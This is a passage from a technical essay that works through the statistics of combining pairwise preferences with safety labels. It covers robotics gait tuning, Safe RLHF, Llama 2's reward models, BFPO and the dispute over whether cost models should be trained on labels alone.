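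Down-weighting keeps the simple product and corrects its width. Statisticians call a product of this kind a composite likelihood: each factor is a correct probability, but the factors are not independent. With enough data the estimates still approach the true utilities, as they do in the 100-round example. Let $J$ be the information that the product claims to get from each round, and $K$ the actual variance of the slope of its logarithm. For $n$ rounds,

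$$\text{claimed variance} = \frac{1}{nJ}, \qquad \text{actual variance} = \frac{K}{nJ^2}.$$

If the answers were independent, $J$ and $K$ would be equal. For the gap in the example, $J$ is 0.555 and $K$ is 0.927. Raising the whole product to the power $J/K$, or about 0.60, would correct the reported standard error.

This remedy takes little computation, and here it loses almost no precision, since the product's estimate was nearly as precise as the shared-error model's. But a single power can't correct every quantity. The standard error for the average of the two utilities was already right, and a power of 0.60 would make it about 29 per cent too large. Applying the power only to the comparisons doesn't work either, because the fit still overstates the precision of the gap estimate unless the power is zero. Estimating $K$ also takes many independent rounds, sessions or annotators. Forty trials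 with one exoskeleton user are a single session, so the designer would have to guess the power. Down-weighting also doesn't remove the bias caused by an agreement rule, because the individual comparison factors are wrong under such a rule.

### Choosing items from past answers

Both robotics groups use earlier answers to choose what to test next, whether a gait or a controller setting, which may look like another violation of independence. It isn't one, as long as the program bases its choices only on recorded data and on random numbers unrelated to the utilities. If $a_i$ is the item or pair chosen at step $i$, $y_i$ the answer and $D_{i-1}$ everything recorded before, the probability of the whole session is

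$$\prod_i P(a_i \mid D_{i-1})\,P(y_i \mid a_i, r).$$

The first factor describes the program's choice and doesn't contain $r$. It is the same for every possible set of utilities, so it cancels when we calculate the posterior. Only the second factor, the ordinary likelihood, remains.

Simple averages don't have this protection. Suppose a gait lies exactly at the threshold, and the program tries it a second time only if the first label was "safe". The average share of "safe" labels is 37.5 per cent, although each label has a 50 per cent chance of being "safe". A Bayesian fit avoids this bias because it uses the probability of each label, not the raw share. If the prior and the noise model are right, then among gaits it gives a 70 per cent chance of being safe, 70 per cent are safe.

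The argument fails if something outside the record affects the choice. An experimenter who sees the user wince and skips the next gait is acting on information about $r$ that the program doesn't have. The argument also fails if the user decides which questions to answer. Li and colleagues made comparisons optional for their users. Ji and colleagues let annotators withdraw items, and their list of unmarkable cases includes pairs where neither text is clearly better and the choice would be a matter of taste.

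When people skip close comparisons, their recorded answers make them look more decisive than they are. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, and the user answers only when their impressions of the two differ by more than 1. A then wins 86 per cent of the recorded comparisons instead of 76, and the fitted gap is 1.55. Recording "too close to call" as a third answer, with its own probability in the likelihood, would remove this bias.

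## Can performance and safety share one utility?

A single utility can represent both performance and safety only if, as Cosner and colleagues assume, every unsafe item is worse than every safe one. If gait $a$ is unsafe and gait $b$ is safe, then

$$r(a) < \beta \le r(b).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user should then prefer $b$ to $a$ in more than half of their comparisons, however slow or awkward $b$ is.

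Whether users behave this way depends partly on the question they are asked. Cosner and colleagues describe comparisons as feedback about performance and labels as feedback about safety. A user who takes that division literally can prefer a fast, unsafe gait to a slow, safe one and still label both correctly. If we instead ask which gait the user would rather have the robot use, safety will probably affect the answer. The severity of the danger also matters, because people are more willing to accept a mild hazard for speed than a serious one. Cosner and colleagues treat unsafe settings as undesirable rather than catastrophic.

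### Two correct labels, both reversed

Suppose gait F is fast and unsafe, and gait S is slow and safe. The user compares their performance ten times and prefers F every time. The user also labels each gait once, calling F unsafe and S safe. All twelve answers are correct. With a threshold of 0, noise scales of 1 and no prior, the fitting program minimises

$$L = 10\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r_F-r_S)}\big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{r_F}\big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{-r_S}\big).$$

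If we replace $r_F$ with $-r_S$ and $r_S$ with $-r_F$, this function stays the same. It also has only one minimum, so the best fit must have the form $r_F = x$ and $r_S = -x$. Substituting and setting the slope to zero gives

$$10\,\sigma(-2x) = \sigma(x).$$

With $t = e^x$, this becomes

$$t^3-9t-10 = (t+2)(t^2-2t-5) = 0.$$

The only positive solution is $t = 1+\sqrt{6}$, so $x = \log(1+\sqrt{6}) \approx 1.24$. The fit puts the unsafe gait at +1.24 and the safe gait at −1.24, which reverses both labels. The model gives F a 78 per cent chance of being labelled safe.

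| Utilities of F and S | Ten comparisons | Two labels | All twelve answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24, −1.24 | 0.446 | 0.051 | 0.0225 |
| 0, 0 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 0.00024 |
| −1.24, 1.24 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.60 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

If we constrain the program so that neither gait falls on the wrong side of the threshold, its best fit places both exactly on the threshold. The reversed fit has 92 times the likelihood of the constrained fit.

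The user made no errors, but the model has to treat some of the answers as wrong. It must either put at least one gait on the wrong side of the safety threshold or give F the lower utility and treat all ten comparisons as mistakes. Adding a prior doesn't fix this. If the two gaits' utilities are independent under the prior, each with variance 1, the estimates shrink to +0.85 for F and −0.85 for S, which still leaves both gaits on the wrong side of the threshold. The error also spreads to untried gaits. A gait whose utility has a prior correlation of 0.8 with F's and none with S's would get an estimate of 0.68 and look safe.

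Two functions remove the contradiction. Performance can be higher for F while safety is higher for S, and all twelve answers then fit.

### Separate questions in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues took this approach with language models in 2023. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other starts to lay out a plan. The plan is more helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, but the refusal is less harmful, so a single ranking would have to discard one of these judgments.

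For each prompt, the model in training wrote three to six responses, which made between 3 and 15 pairs. Annotators first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. A data company chose the annotators from about 200 candidates, keeping the 70 whose assessment answers matched the researchers' at least 90 per cent of the time.

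Only the helpfulness comparisons train the reward model, while the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train the cost model. Dai and colleagues add in the later conference version that conventional preference models have difficulty capturing the safety threshold.

Safe RLHF therefore still assumes a single scale, but only for harm, with every unsafe response more harmful than every safe one. This is easier to accept because both questions concern harm, but it can still fail. A vulgar joke may count as unsafe under the category for offensive language, while careless financial advice may fall under no category and so count as safe. An annotator could reasonably rank the advice as more harmful.

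### Training with a limit on cost

Once both models are fitted, the aim is to train a language model $\pi_\theta$ that earns as much reward as possible without producing any response with a positive cost:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

Nobody can check every response a model might give, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. They define

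$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d,$$

and require $J_C(\theta) \le 0$. The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in those rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm, combines the two goals:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

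The program alternates between updating the language model and updating the price, using the rule

$$\log\lambda_{k+1} = \log\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k).$$

For example, if $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and the average cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. When the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness gets more weight. The developers choose $d$, $\alpha$ and the starting value of $\lambda$, but they don't have to fix the relative weight of helpfulness and harm.

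### The evidence from 2023

Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00 and 66.53 per cent) than when they gave one overall preference (61.65 per cent). These differences are larger than they look, because two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Correcting for this gives 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work, and the rate at which they approved it fell from at least 90 per cent with separate questions to below 80 per cent with the single question.

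But early consultations with the annotation team suggested that workers might struggle with what Dai and colleagues call "artificially decoupled" preferences, so the researchers wrote guides to help them. A robotics team that asked about performance and safety separately might need to write similar guides.

The next table gives the models' accuracy on held-out data. For the last column, Dai and colleagues trained unified models on a balanced sample from all three rounds.

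| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

A ranking accuracy of 70.44 per cent is better than it may seem. If the 66.53 per cent agreement describes the harmlessness rankings, and annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, then each is right about 79 per cent of the time. Even a perfect cost model would match a single annotator's answers no more often than that. Safety classification accuracy fell after the first round, when the researchers began red-teaming (writing prompts to provoke harmful answers).

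The mix of response pairs also changed. In the first round, the data had 12,811 pairs with two safe responses, 13,687 with two unsafe responses and 4,837 with one of each. By the third round these numbers were 27,639, 1,973 and 3,688. A comparison can directly contradict a pair of safety labels only when the labels differ, as they did in 15 per cent of pairs in the first round and 11 per cent in the third. The damage a single scale would do depends on how often the unsafe response in these mixed pairs is also the more helpful one.

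Over the three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 per cent. Alpaca-7B was small even for 2023. Human judges' comparisons gave the final model an Elo rating 364 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different numerical scale, so these gaps mean that the judges would prefer the final model about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

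We can't credit this improvement to separate scales alone, because the process also included repeated training and new red-team prompts. Dai and colleagues ran a closer test by collecting overall preferences for the first-round responses and training a model on them with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. But that baseline used comparisons without safety labels, so it doesn't show how a single utility fitted to both would have performed.

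They also tried multiplying the cost by a fixed weight and subtracting it from the reward, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. GPT-4 judged the results with weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than those with the adjustable multiplier.

In another test, a plain safety classifier supplied the cost, and harmlessness again improved much less, plausibly because a classifier only has to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Harmlessness comparisons also rank the responses within each group, so training can reward a change from very harmful to slightly harmful.

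Later work still separates helpfulness from harmlessness but changes the labels and the cost model. The version of *PKU-SafeRLHF* published by Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) expands the 14 harm categories to 19 and contains 265,000 question–answer pairs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a cost model trained on safety labels alone, using prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The cost model outputs the probability that a response is unsafe, and only the reward model learns from comparisons. This design conflicts with Dai and colleagues' result with the plain classifier, so researchers still disagree about whether a cost model needs comparisons.

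### The case for one scale

Separate scales for performance and harm need more data than a shared one. Someone who judges the two separately answers two comparison questions per pair instead of one. An exoskeleton user with time for only 40 trials would have to give enough answers to fit two functions. Answers about one function would also provide no information about the other, unless the designer modelled a correlation between them.

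A single utility is also simpler to use. The program searches for the highest utility above $\beta$, and the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give safety relative to performance or adjust a multiplier during training. If users already weigh safety properly when they compare two gaits, asking them to judge safety and performance separately may discard information about how they trade one off against the other.

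*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives a condition under which comparisons from many people do rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one. It assumes that people want different things but all dislike danger. At each step of a trajectory, person $z$ receives a personal reward $r_{\text{user}}$, and everyone receives the same penalty of $-K$ if the step is unsafe. A pair of trajectories is "consistent" if everyone agrees on which is better.

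Let $M$ be the largest size of any personal reward and $L$ the number of steps. A safe trajectory has a total utility of at least $-LM$. An unsafe one has at least one penalised step, so its total is at most $LM-K$. Every safe trajectory is therefore better than every unsafe one, for every person, if

$$-LM > LM-K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K > 2LM.$$

For example, with ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, a penalty of 21 is enough. An unsafe trajectory then has a utility of at most −11, and a safe one has at least −10. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from people with such utilities ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

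The theorem resolves the reversal example only if the user's comparisons include the penalty. A user who compares gaits on performance alone effectively has $K = 0$. The required penalty also grows with the length of the trajectory, since one unsafe step must outweigh everything the user likes about the rest of the walk. The theorem covers only comparisons, so we would still need safety labels to locate the threshold.

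Lin and Brown tested the idea in two simulated movement tasks, in which one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, as the theorem predicts. But it was too high for whatever the majority liked, such as a particular speed.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the majority determines the whole ranking. Take every pair of trajectories on which users disagree, and count how many other trajectories a given group ranks between the two. Let $N$ be the smallest such count, and let $T$ be the total number of trajectories. The learned ranking matches that group's own ranking exactly if the group supplies more than

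$$\frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

of the data. With 100 trajectories and $N = 20$, that is 82.5 per cent.

Sharing one utility causes trouble when an engineer reuses the learned reward to keep a robot safe on a new task. The learned reward has to be added to the new task's reward with some weight, which brings back the trade-off that a single scale was supposed to avoid. Lin and Brown found that the results depended heavily on this weight, so they stopped combining rewards. Their method instead learns a set of skills from the crowd's comparisons and trains a higher-level program to combine those skills for the new task.

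### Safety labels inside a safety model

Other designs fall between a single utility and full separation. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on its language models of that name, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta's researchers added an auxiliary loss to the safety model to train it on safety labels as well as comparisons. The two goals therefore do not share one utility, and the safety model is close in structure to the cost model in Safe RLHF. The auxiliary loss raised the share of unsafe responses that the model identified from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent, while its average ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent.

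Each model scored higher on its own test. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model ranked 63.2 per cent of pairs correctly and the safety model 56.2 per cent. On the safety test, the safety model ranked 64.5 per cent correctly and the helpfulness model 62.8 per cent. The small gap on the safety test is weak evidence that the goals need separate models, but the helpfulness model had also trained on some safety data, which may have narrowed the gap. Meta also found it useful to make a tenth of the safety model's training data about helpfulness, especially for pairs in which both responses were safe, perhaps because people choose the more helpful response when they see no danger in either.

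During training, Meta's researchers combined the two scores, $R_s$ for safety and $R_h$ for helpfulness, with a rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses with a safety score below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. The rule doesn't guarantee that safe responses score higher than unsafe ones. For an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a combined score of 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

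### A combined ranking with safety first

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) builds a single ranking from helpfulness comparisons and safety labels. Safe, helpful responses come first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones. Unsafe responses come last, with the less helpful ones ranked higher because a more helpful answer to a dangerous request does more harm.

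Their method trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For each pair, let $h$ be the more helpful response and $u$ the less helpful one, and let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The target for the pair is

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}s(h)-\tfrac{1}{2}s(u)-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}{\pi_\theta(u)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}-\frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

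The logarithm measures how far the trained model favours $h$ over $u$ compared with a reference model, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the targets pull. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the targets are:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

The last row covers the reversal example. The user prefers the fast gait in all ten comparisons, but the labels make each one count as evidence for the slow, safe gait. The method therefore depends heavily on the labels being right. If someone mislabels the fast gait as safe, the target changes from −1.0 to 0.5, and all ten comparisons count as evidence for the fast gait instead.

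Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses, numbered 1 to 4 in order of helpfulness, of which only 1 and 3 are safe. We can solve this case by hand if every pair counts equally, $\tau = 1$ and the reference model gives all four the same probability. The trained model then ranks the responses in the intended order, choosing response 1 with probability 0.41, response 3 with 0.32, response 4 with 0.15 and response 2 with 0.12.

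The paper lists $\alpha = -0.5$ for its main experiment. With that value in the formula as printed, the safe responses still come first, but response 2 moves above response 4. The sign may be a misprint, but it is worth checking before reusing the method, because it determines whether the more helpful of two unsafe responses ranks higher or lower.

In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data. BFPO scored 13.33 on a helpfulness benchmark and averaged 77.16 on safety tests. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons alone, scored 14.71 and 49.03 on a plain mixture of the same data. A variant called IPO did much better on safety, scoring 13.15 and 74.09, so BFPO's safety advantage over the best simple alternative was about three points. Zhang and colleagues also report that BFPO scored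 higher on safety than Llama 2 and the Safe RLHF model, but these started from different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence of the combined ranking's effect.

### Letting people decline to choose

All these methods make people pick a winner, at least on each question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets them keep both options. It models a person as having two utilities and rejecting an option only if another beats it on both. In the paper's example, one option has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and another has 9.10 and 8.88. The person keeps both because each is better on one utility. The person rejects a third option, with utilities of 7.25 and 1.79, because the first beats it on both.

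From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered both utilities, apart from changes that preserve the order within each. If the user chose among the gaits this way, they would keep both F and S, and the data would contain no votes for the unsafe gait. Choices alone can't show which utility measures safety, because the likelihood stays the same if we swap the two. They also can't place a threshold on either utility. Safety labels attached to one of the utilities could identify it as the safety measure and set its threshold.

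They also show that people who must choose between incomparable options look irrational, because they may answer at random and contradict themselves later. In the reversal example, suppose the user can't weigh speed against safety and picks each gait five times out of ten. A single-utility fit then puts F at −0.10 and S at +0.10. Both gaits are barely on the correct side, and a clear difference in safety appears as a near tie.

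Lexicographic utilities have been proposed for cases in which one criterion must always take priority. They rank options by the first criterion and use the second only to break ties. The main example is an AI system that must obey a shutdown instruction whatever its task is worth. When safety has only two categories and performance is bounded, a finite penalty like Lin and Brown's produces the same order with a single utility. If safety varies continuously and even the smallest improvement in it must outweigh any gain in performance, no single real-valued utility can represent the order, so the designer has to keep separate numbers for safety and performance.

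## Can many comparisons outweigh the safety labels?

Even when harm has its own scale, comparisons and safety labels can push a response's score in opposite directions. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons will outweigh the labels because there are more of them. Annotators who judge $k$ responses to one prompt can give $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 10 for 5 responses and 45 for 10. Each comparison between two safe responses raises the cost of the more harmful one. They argue that with enough comparisons, the cost model will score a response labeled "safe" as unsafe merely because the other responses are safer.

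The count is right, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how many times each label appears in the loss and on what stops the scores from moving further.

### The five-response example

The paper's example has two safe responses, of which the second is slightly more harmful. It fixes the first response's cost at $C_1 = -0.9$ and asks where the second one's cost, $C_2$, will settle. The loss contains $N$ comparisons between the two and $K$ labels on the second:

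$$L(C_2) = N\log\!\big(1+e^{-(C_2-C_1)}\big)+K\log\!\big(1+e^{C_2}\big).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\,\big(1+e^{C_2-C_1}\big).$$

At $C_2 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. Five responses give $N = 10$ and $K = 5$, so $N/K = 2$ and the best value of $C_2$ is about 0.12, which is on the unsafe side. With four responses, $N/K = 1.5$ and the best value is about −0.12, so in this example the error first appears with five responses.

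The example's algebra is correct, but its set-up doesn't match the data it is meant to represent. Ten comparisons among five responses each involve a different pair, so any one response appears in only four. The example applies all ten to a single pair and gives all five labels to one response. It also holds the safer response's $C_1$ fixed, although lowering it would satisfy the comparisons without raising $C_2$.

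In Dai and colleagues' published loss, every pair carries both safety labels, so ten comparisons of the same pair would include ten copies of the second response's label, not five. With $N = K$, the condition becomes $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1-C_2)$, so $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$. The second response stays on the safe side however many times annotators repeat the comparison.

Another example in the paper is meant to show that the Safe RLHF loss heavily penalises a pair that the cost model already scores correctly, with a cost of −0.92 for the safe response and 2.61 for the unsafe one. But the calculation puts the safe response where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. When the positions are corrected, the comparison term is only 0.03 and the two label terms together add 0.41.

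### Ten different pairs

A fairer test uses five safe responses ranked by harm with no ties, compares each pair once and starts all five costs at zero. At zero, each comparison pushes the more harmful response's cost up by 0.5 and the less harmful one's down by 0.5, and each label pushes its response's cost down by 0.5. The table shows the net push on each response's cost, where positive numbers mean a push towards "unsafe".

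| Response | Comparisons only | With one label each | With a label in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful | +2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Second | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Fourth | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Least harmful | −2 | −2.5 | −4 |

If each label counts once, the objection is right about the start of training, because the two most harmful responses move into the unsafe region. In the published loss, each response's label appears in all four of its pairs, so the push from the comparisons and the push from the label cancel for the most harmful response. The same is true for any number of responses $k$, because each response appears in $k-1$ comparisons and gets $k-1$ copies of its label.

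Even with only one label per response, the error doesn't last if training continues. Suppose the five costs have reached 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The comparison terms add up to 1.75 and the label terms to 4.57. Lowering every cost by 3 leaves the comparison terms at 1.75 but cuts the label terms to 0.51. Whatever the gaps between the costs, lowering all five together reduces the loss, and this can continue until every response is on the safe side. The same holds for any positive weight on the labels.

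For a prompt with both safe and unsafe responses, lowering all the costs would eventually move unsafe responses into the safe region. But if every unsafe response ranks as more harmful than every safe one, some set of costs satisfies all the comparisons and labels, and multiplying those costs by a large number brings the whole loss close to zero. So when the rankings and labels agree, the data never force a safe response into the unsafe region.

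Pandit and colleagues also say that the problem worsens as the dataset grows. This is true if the dataset gains more responses per prompt and each label counts once, but not if it gains more prompts, because those add labels and comparisons in the same proportion. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained cost models for systems that answer questions about images, using two responses to each prompt. When they increased the data from 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons, ranking accuracy rose from 54.5 to 80.4 per cent, and accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones rose from 66.1 to 89.7 per cent.

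### What can still cause the error

Comparisons can outweigh the labels if training stops early. With one label for each of the five responses and gradient descent with a step size of 1, the cost of the most harmful response rises to 1.5 at the first step and doesn't fall below zero until the eighth. A real network takes thousands of smaller steps on different prompts, so the exact count doesn't carry over, but a developer who stops early may leave some safe responses with costs above zero. With a label in every pair and small steps, the cost of the most harmful response never goes above zero. The other responses' costs fall first, which weakens the upward push from its comparisons, and its labels then pull its cost down too.

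Regularisation can have the same effect, because it penalises the large negative costs needed to fit the labels. If each cost has a prior with mean zero and variance 1, and each label counts once, the best fit gives the two most harmful responses costs of 0.45 and 0.02. The prior variance has to reach about 10 before the cost of the most harmful response falls below zero. With a label in every pair, the two costs are −0.39 and −0.72 even when the variance is 1.

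Dai and colleagues added a penalty on squared costs, with a coefficient of 0 in the first round of training and 0.01 in the next two. With their loss, no such penalty, however strong, can raise a safe response's cost to zero or above in this example. If the most harmful response had a cost of zero or more, its four comparisons would push that cost up by less than 2 in total, while its four label copies would push it down by at least 2. The penalty would never push it up, so the best-fitting cost must be below zero.

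Limited capacity is a different problem, because the network may be unable to lower all five costs together without also lowering the costs of unsafe responses elsewhere. A network that responds mainly to alarming words can't give a low cost to an account of how forensic laboratories detect poison and a high cost to a recipe for poisoning someone. Pandit and colleagues report errors of this kind, such as the Safe RLHF cost model giving an unsafe score to harmless advice about killing time at an airport. Too many comparisons wouldn't explain why the word "killing" matters. Errors that depend on particular words suggest that the network lacked suitable training examples or couldn't use them.

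Conflicting answers can also cause the error, and more training won't remove it. Suppose annotators label response S safe and response U unsafe, but rank S as more harmful. With one such pair, minimizing the published loss gives both responses a score of exactly zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. If the comparison were weighted any more than the labels, the fitted model would score S as unsafe and U as safe.

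### A cost model trained on labels alone

Pandit and colleagues avoid the conflict by training their cost model only on safety labels. To build it, they retrain the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safe conversation. Their training data are 2,500 labeled prompts and responses, including harmless responses that contain alarming words.

In one test, they took the Safe RLHF language model's responses to 1,000 prompts. Their cost model passed 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94, and reviewers agreed on 86. Reviewers therefore agreed with about 91 per cent of each model's passes, but the Safe RLHF model rejected far more safe responses.

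They also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The desired verdict on a response to a harmless prompt was to accept it. When the Safe RLHF language model wrote the responses, the labels-only cost model accepted 225 of the 250, and the Safe RLHF cost model accepted 18. Human reviewers accepted 221, so the labels-only model accepted at least four responses that the reviewers did not.

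Their own data were designed to contain misleading words, so the most relevant test is the one where they trained their model on the Safe RLHF data instead. The two cost models had the following results on 1,000 held-out responses from that dataset.

| Cost model | Safe responses passed | Unsafe responses caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
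| Labels only | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

The 57.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the accuracies of 84.5 to 95.6 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported for their cost models. It also fits poorly with a result in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Liu, Zheng and Sun used Dai and colleagues' evaluation method to score the first Safe RLHF language model's responses to 2,000 prompts, and found an average cost of −11.64 with a spread of about 10. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 87 per cent of the responses scored as safe. Their prompts were different, but a cost model that rejects nine safe responses in ten would be unlikely to produce such a low average.

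A different version of the cost model or a misplaced cut-off might explain the discrepancy. We could test the second possibility by moving the cut-off. If that restored most of the accuracy, the model would be ranking responses correctly but with its zero point in the wrong place. If it didn't, the problem would be in the scores themselves.

The same-data test also doesn't isolate the effect of removing comparisons. Dai and colleagues started from the original LLaMA-7B, which had no safety training, while the labels-only model started from a later model that had a lot of safety training. A clean test would train the same network on the same labels, once with the comparison term and once without it.

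Pandit and colleagues separated the effects of two of their changes on the finished language models. One change was to the cost model. The other replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds a limit. The table shows how many responses human reviewers judged safe on the paper's own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

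| Cost model | Training objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Labels only | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Changing only the cost model added 11 points on the first set and 14 on the second. Changing both added 30 and 35 points, more than the two separate gains combined. Much of the headline improvement therefore also depends on the new objective. "Labels only" involves a new dataset and a new starting network as well as a new loss.

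Without comparisons, the cost model loses most of its information about how to rank unsafe responses. A rude remark and a workable plan for an attack both carry the label "unsafe", and the loss is lowest when the model gives both a probability near 1. The model may give one a higher probability than the other, but that probability measures how likely a response is to break a rule, not how much harm it would do. Pandit and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using severity scales.

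This loss of order may explain why their results seem to contradict Dai and colleagues' poor results with a plain classifier. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the less harmful of two responses, a test that also gives credit for making an unsafe response less harmful. The table above counts only responses that pass the threshold for safety, so a classifier could do well there and poorly in the GPT-4 test.

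### Setting the weight

Developers who keep both terms can control the balance between them directly. Ji and colleagues multiply the label terms in the Safe RLHF-V loss by a constant, which I call $w$ to avoid confusion with the number of responses. For the conflicting pair S and U, $w = 2$ gives S a cost of −0.53 and U a cost of 0.53, which agrees with both labels. With $w = 0.5$, the costs are 0.42 and −0.42, which contradicts both labels. The paper's main ablations vary the amount of data and the multiplier used in training the language model, but not $w$, so they don't show which value works best.

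One simple choice is to give every response equal weight. The published loss balances labels and comparisons within each prompt, but not across prompts. A prompt with six responses contributes 15 pairs and one with three contributes 3, so the first has five times the influence with only twice the responses. Dividing each prompt's terms by $k-1$, where $k$ is its number of responses, corrects this. Each response's label then counts once in total, and its comparisons together also count once.

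Developers can also train the cost model with several weights and keep the one that gives held-out labels the highest likelihood. Likelihood is more informative than accuracy because a safe response with a cost of 0.1 and one with a cost of 3 each count as one error, but their negative log-likelihoods are 0.74 and 3.05. Developers should keep all the data for a prompt in the same split, because splitting by pair could put the same response and its label in both training and test data. They should also check ranking accuracy, since a weight chosen only to predict labels may make the model worse at ranking unsafe responses.

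Fitting the noise scales makes the balance between comparisons and labels depend on how reliable each is. With $c_p = 1$, a label on a response at zero pushes with a force of $1/(2c_o)$. If labels are twice as noisy as comparisons, each copy pushes by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the most harmful of the five safe responses again starts with a net push of +1 towards "unsafe". This isn't necessarily a fault, since less reliable labels should have less influence, but it makes early stopping riskier. Developers would also need to fit $c_o$ on held-out answers, because a large network can learn every training label. The best-fitting $c_o$ on the training data would then shrink towards zero, as if annotators never made mistakes.

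## How does the fitted model choose what to try next?

In robotics, every trial takes a person's time and may be uncomfortable or dangerous. The program therefore refits the utilities after each round of answers and uses the new estimates and their standard deviations to choose the next gait or controller setting.

### The region of interest

Li and colleagues first narrow the choice with a rule. The program considers behaviour $a$ only if

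$$\hat r(a)+\lambda\,\hat\sigma(a) > \beta,$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the estimated utility and $\hat\sigma(a)$ is its standard deviation. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the length scale or the multiplier that shared this symbol earlier. The behaviours that pass make up the region of interest. A positive $\lambda$ gives uncertain behaviours the benefit of the doubt, and a negative one counts uncertainty against them.

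The table applies the rule to two gaits from the earlier example, with a threshold of 0. The user called gait B safe but preferred gait A to it. Nobody has tried the other gait, which has a prior correlation of 0.8 with gait A.

| Gait | Estimate | Standard deviation | Left side at $\lambda = +0.5$ | Left side at $\lambda = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Untried, similar to A | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.13 |

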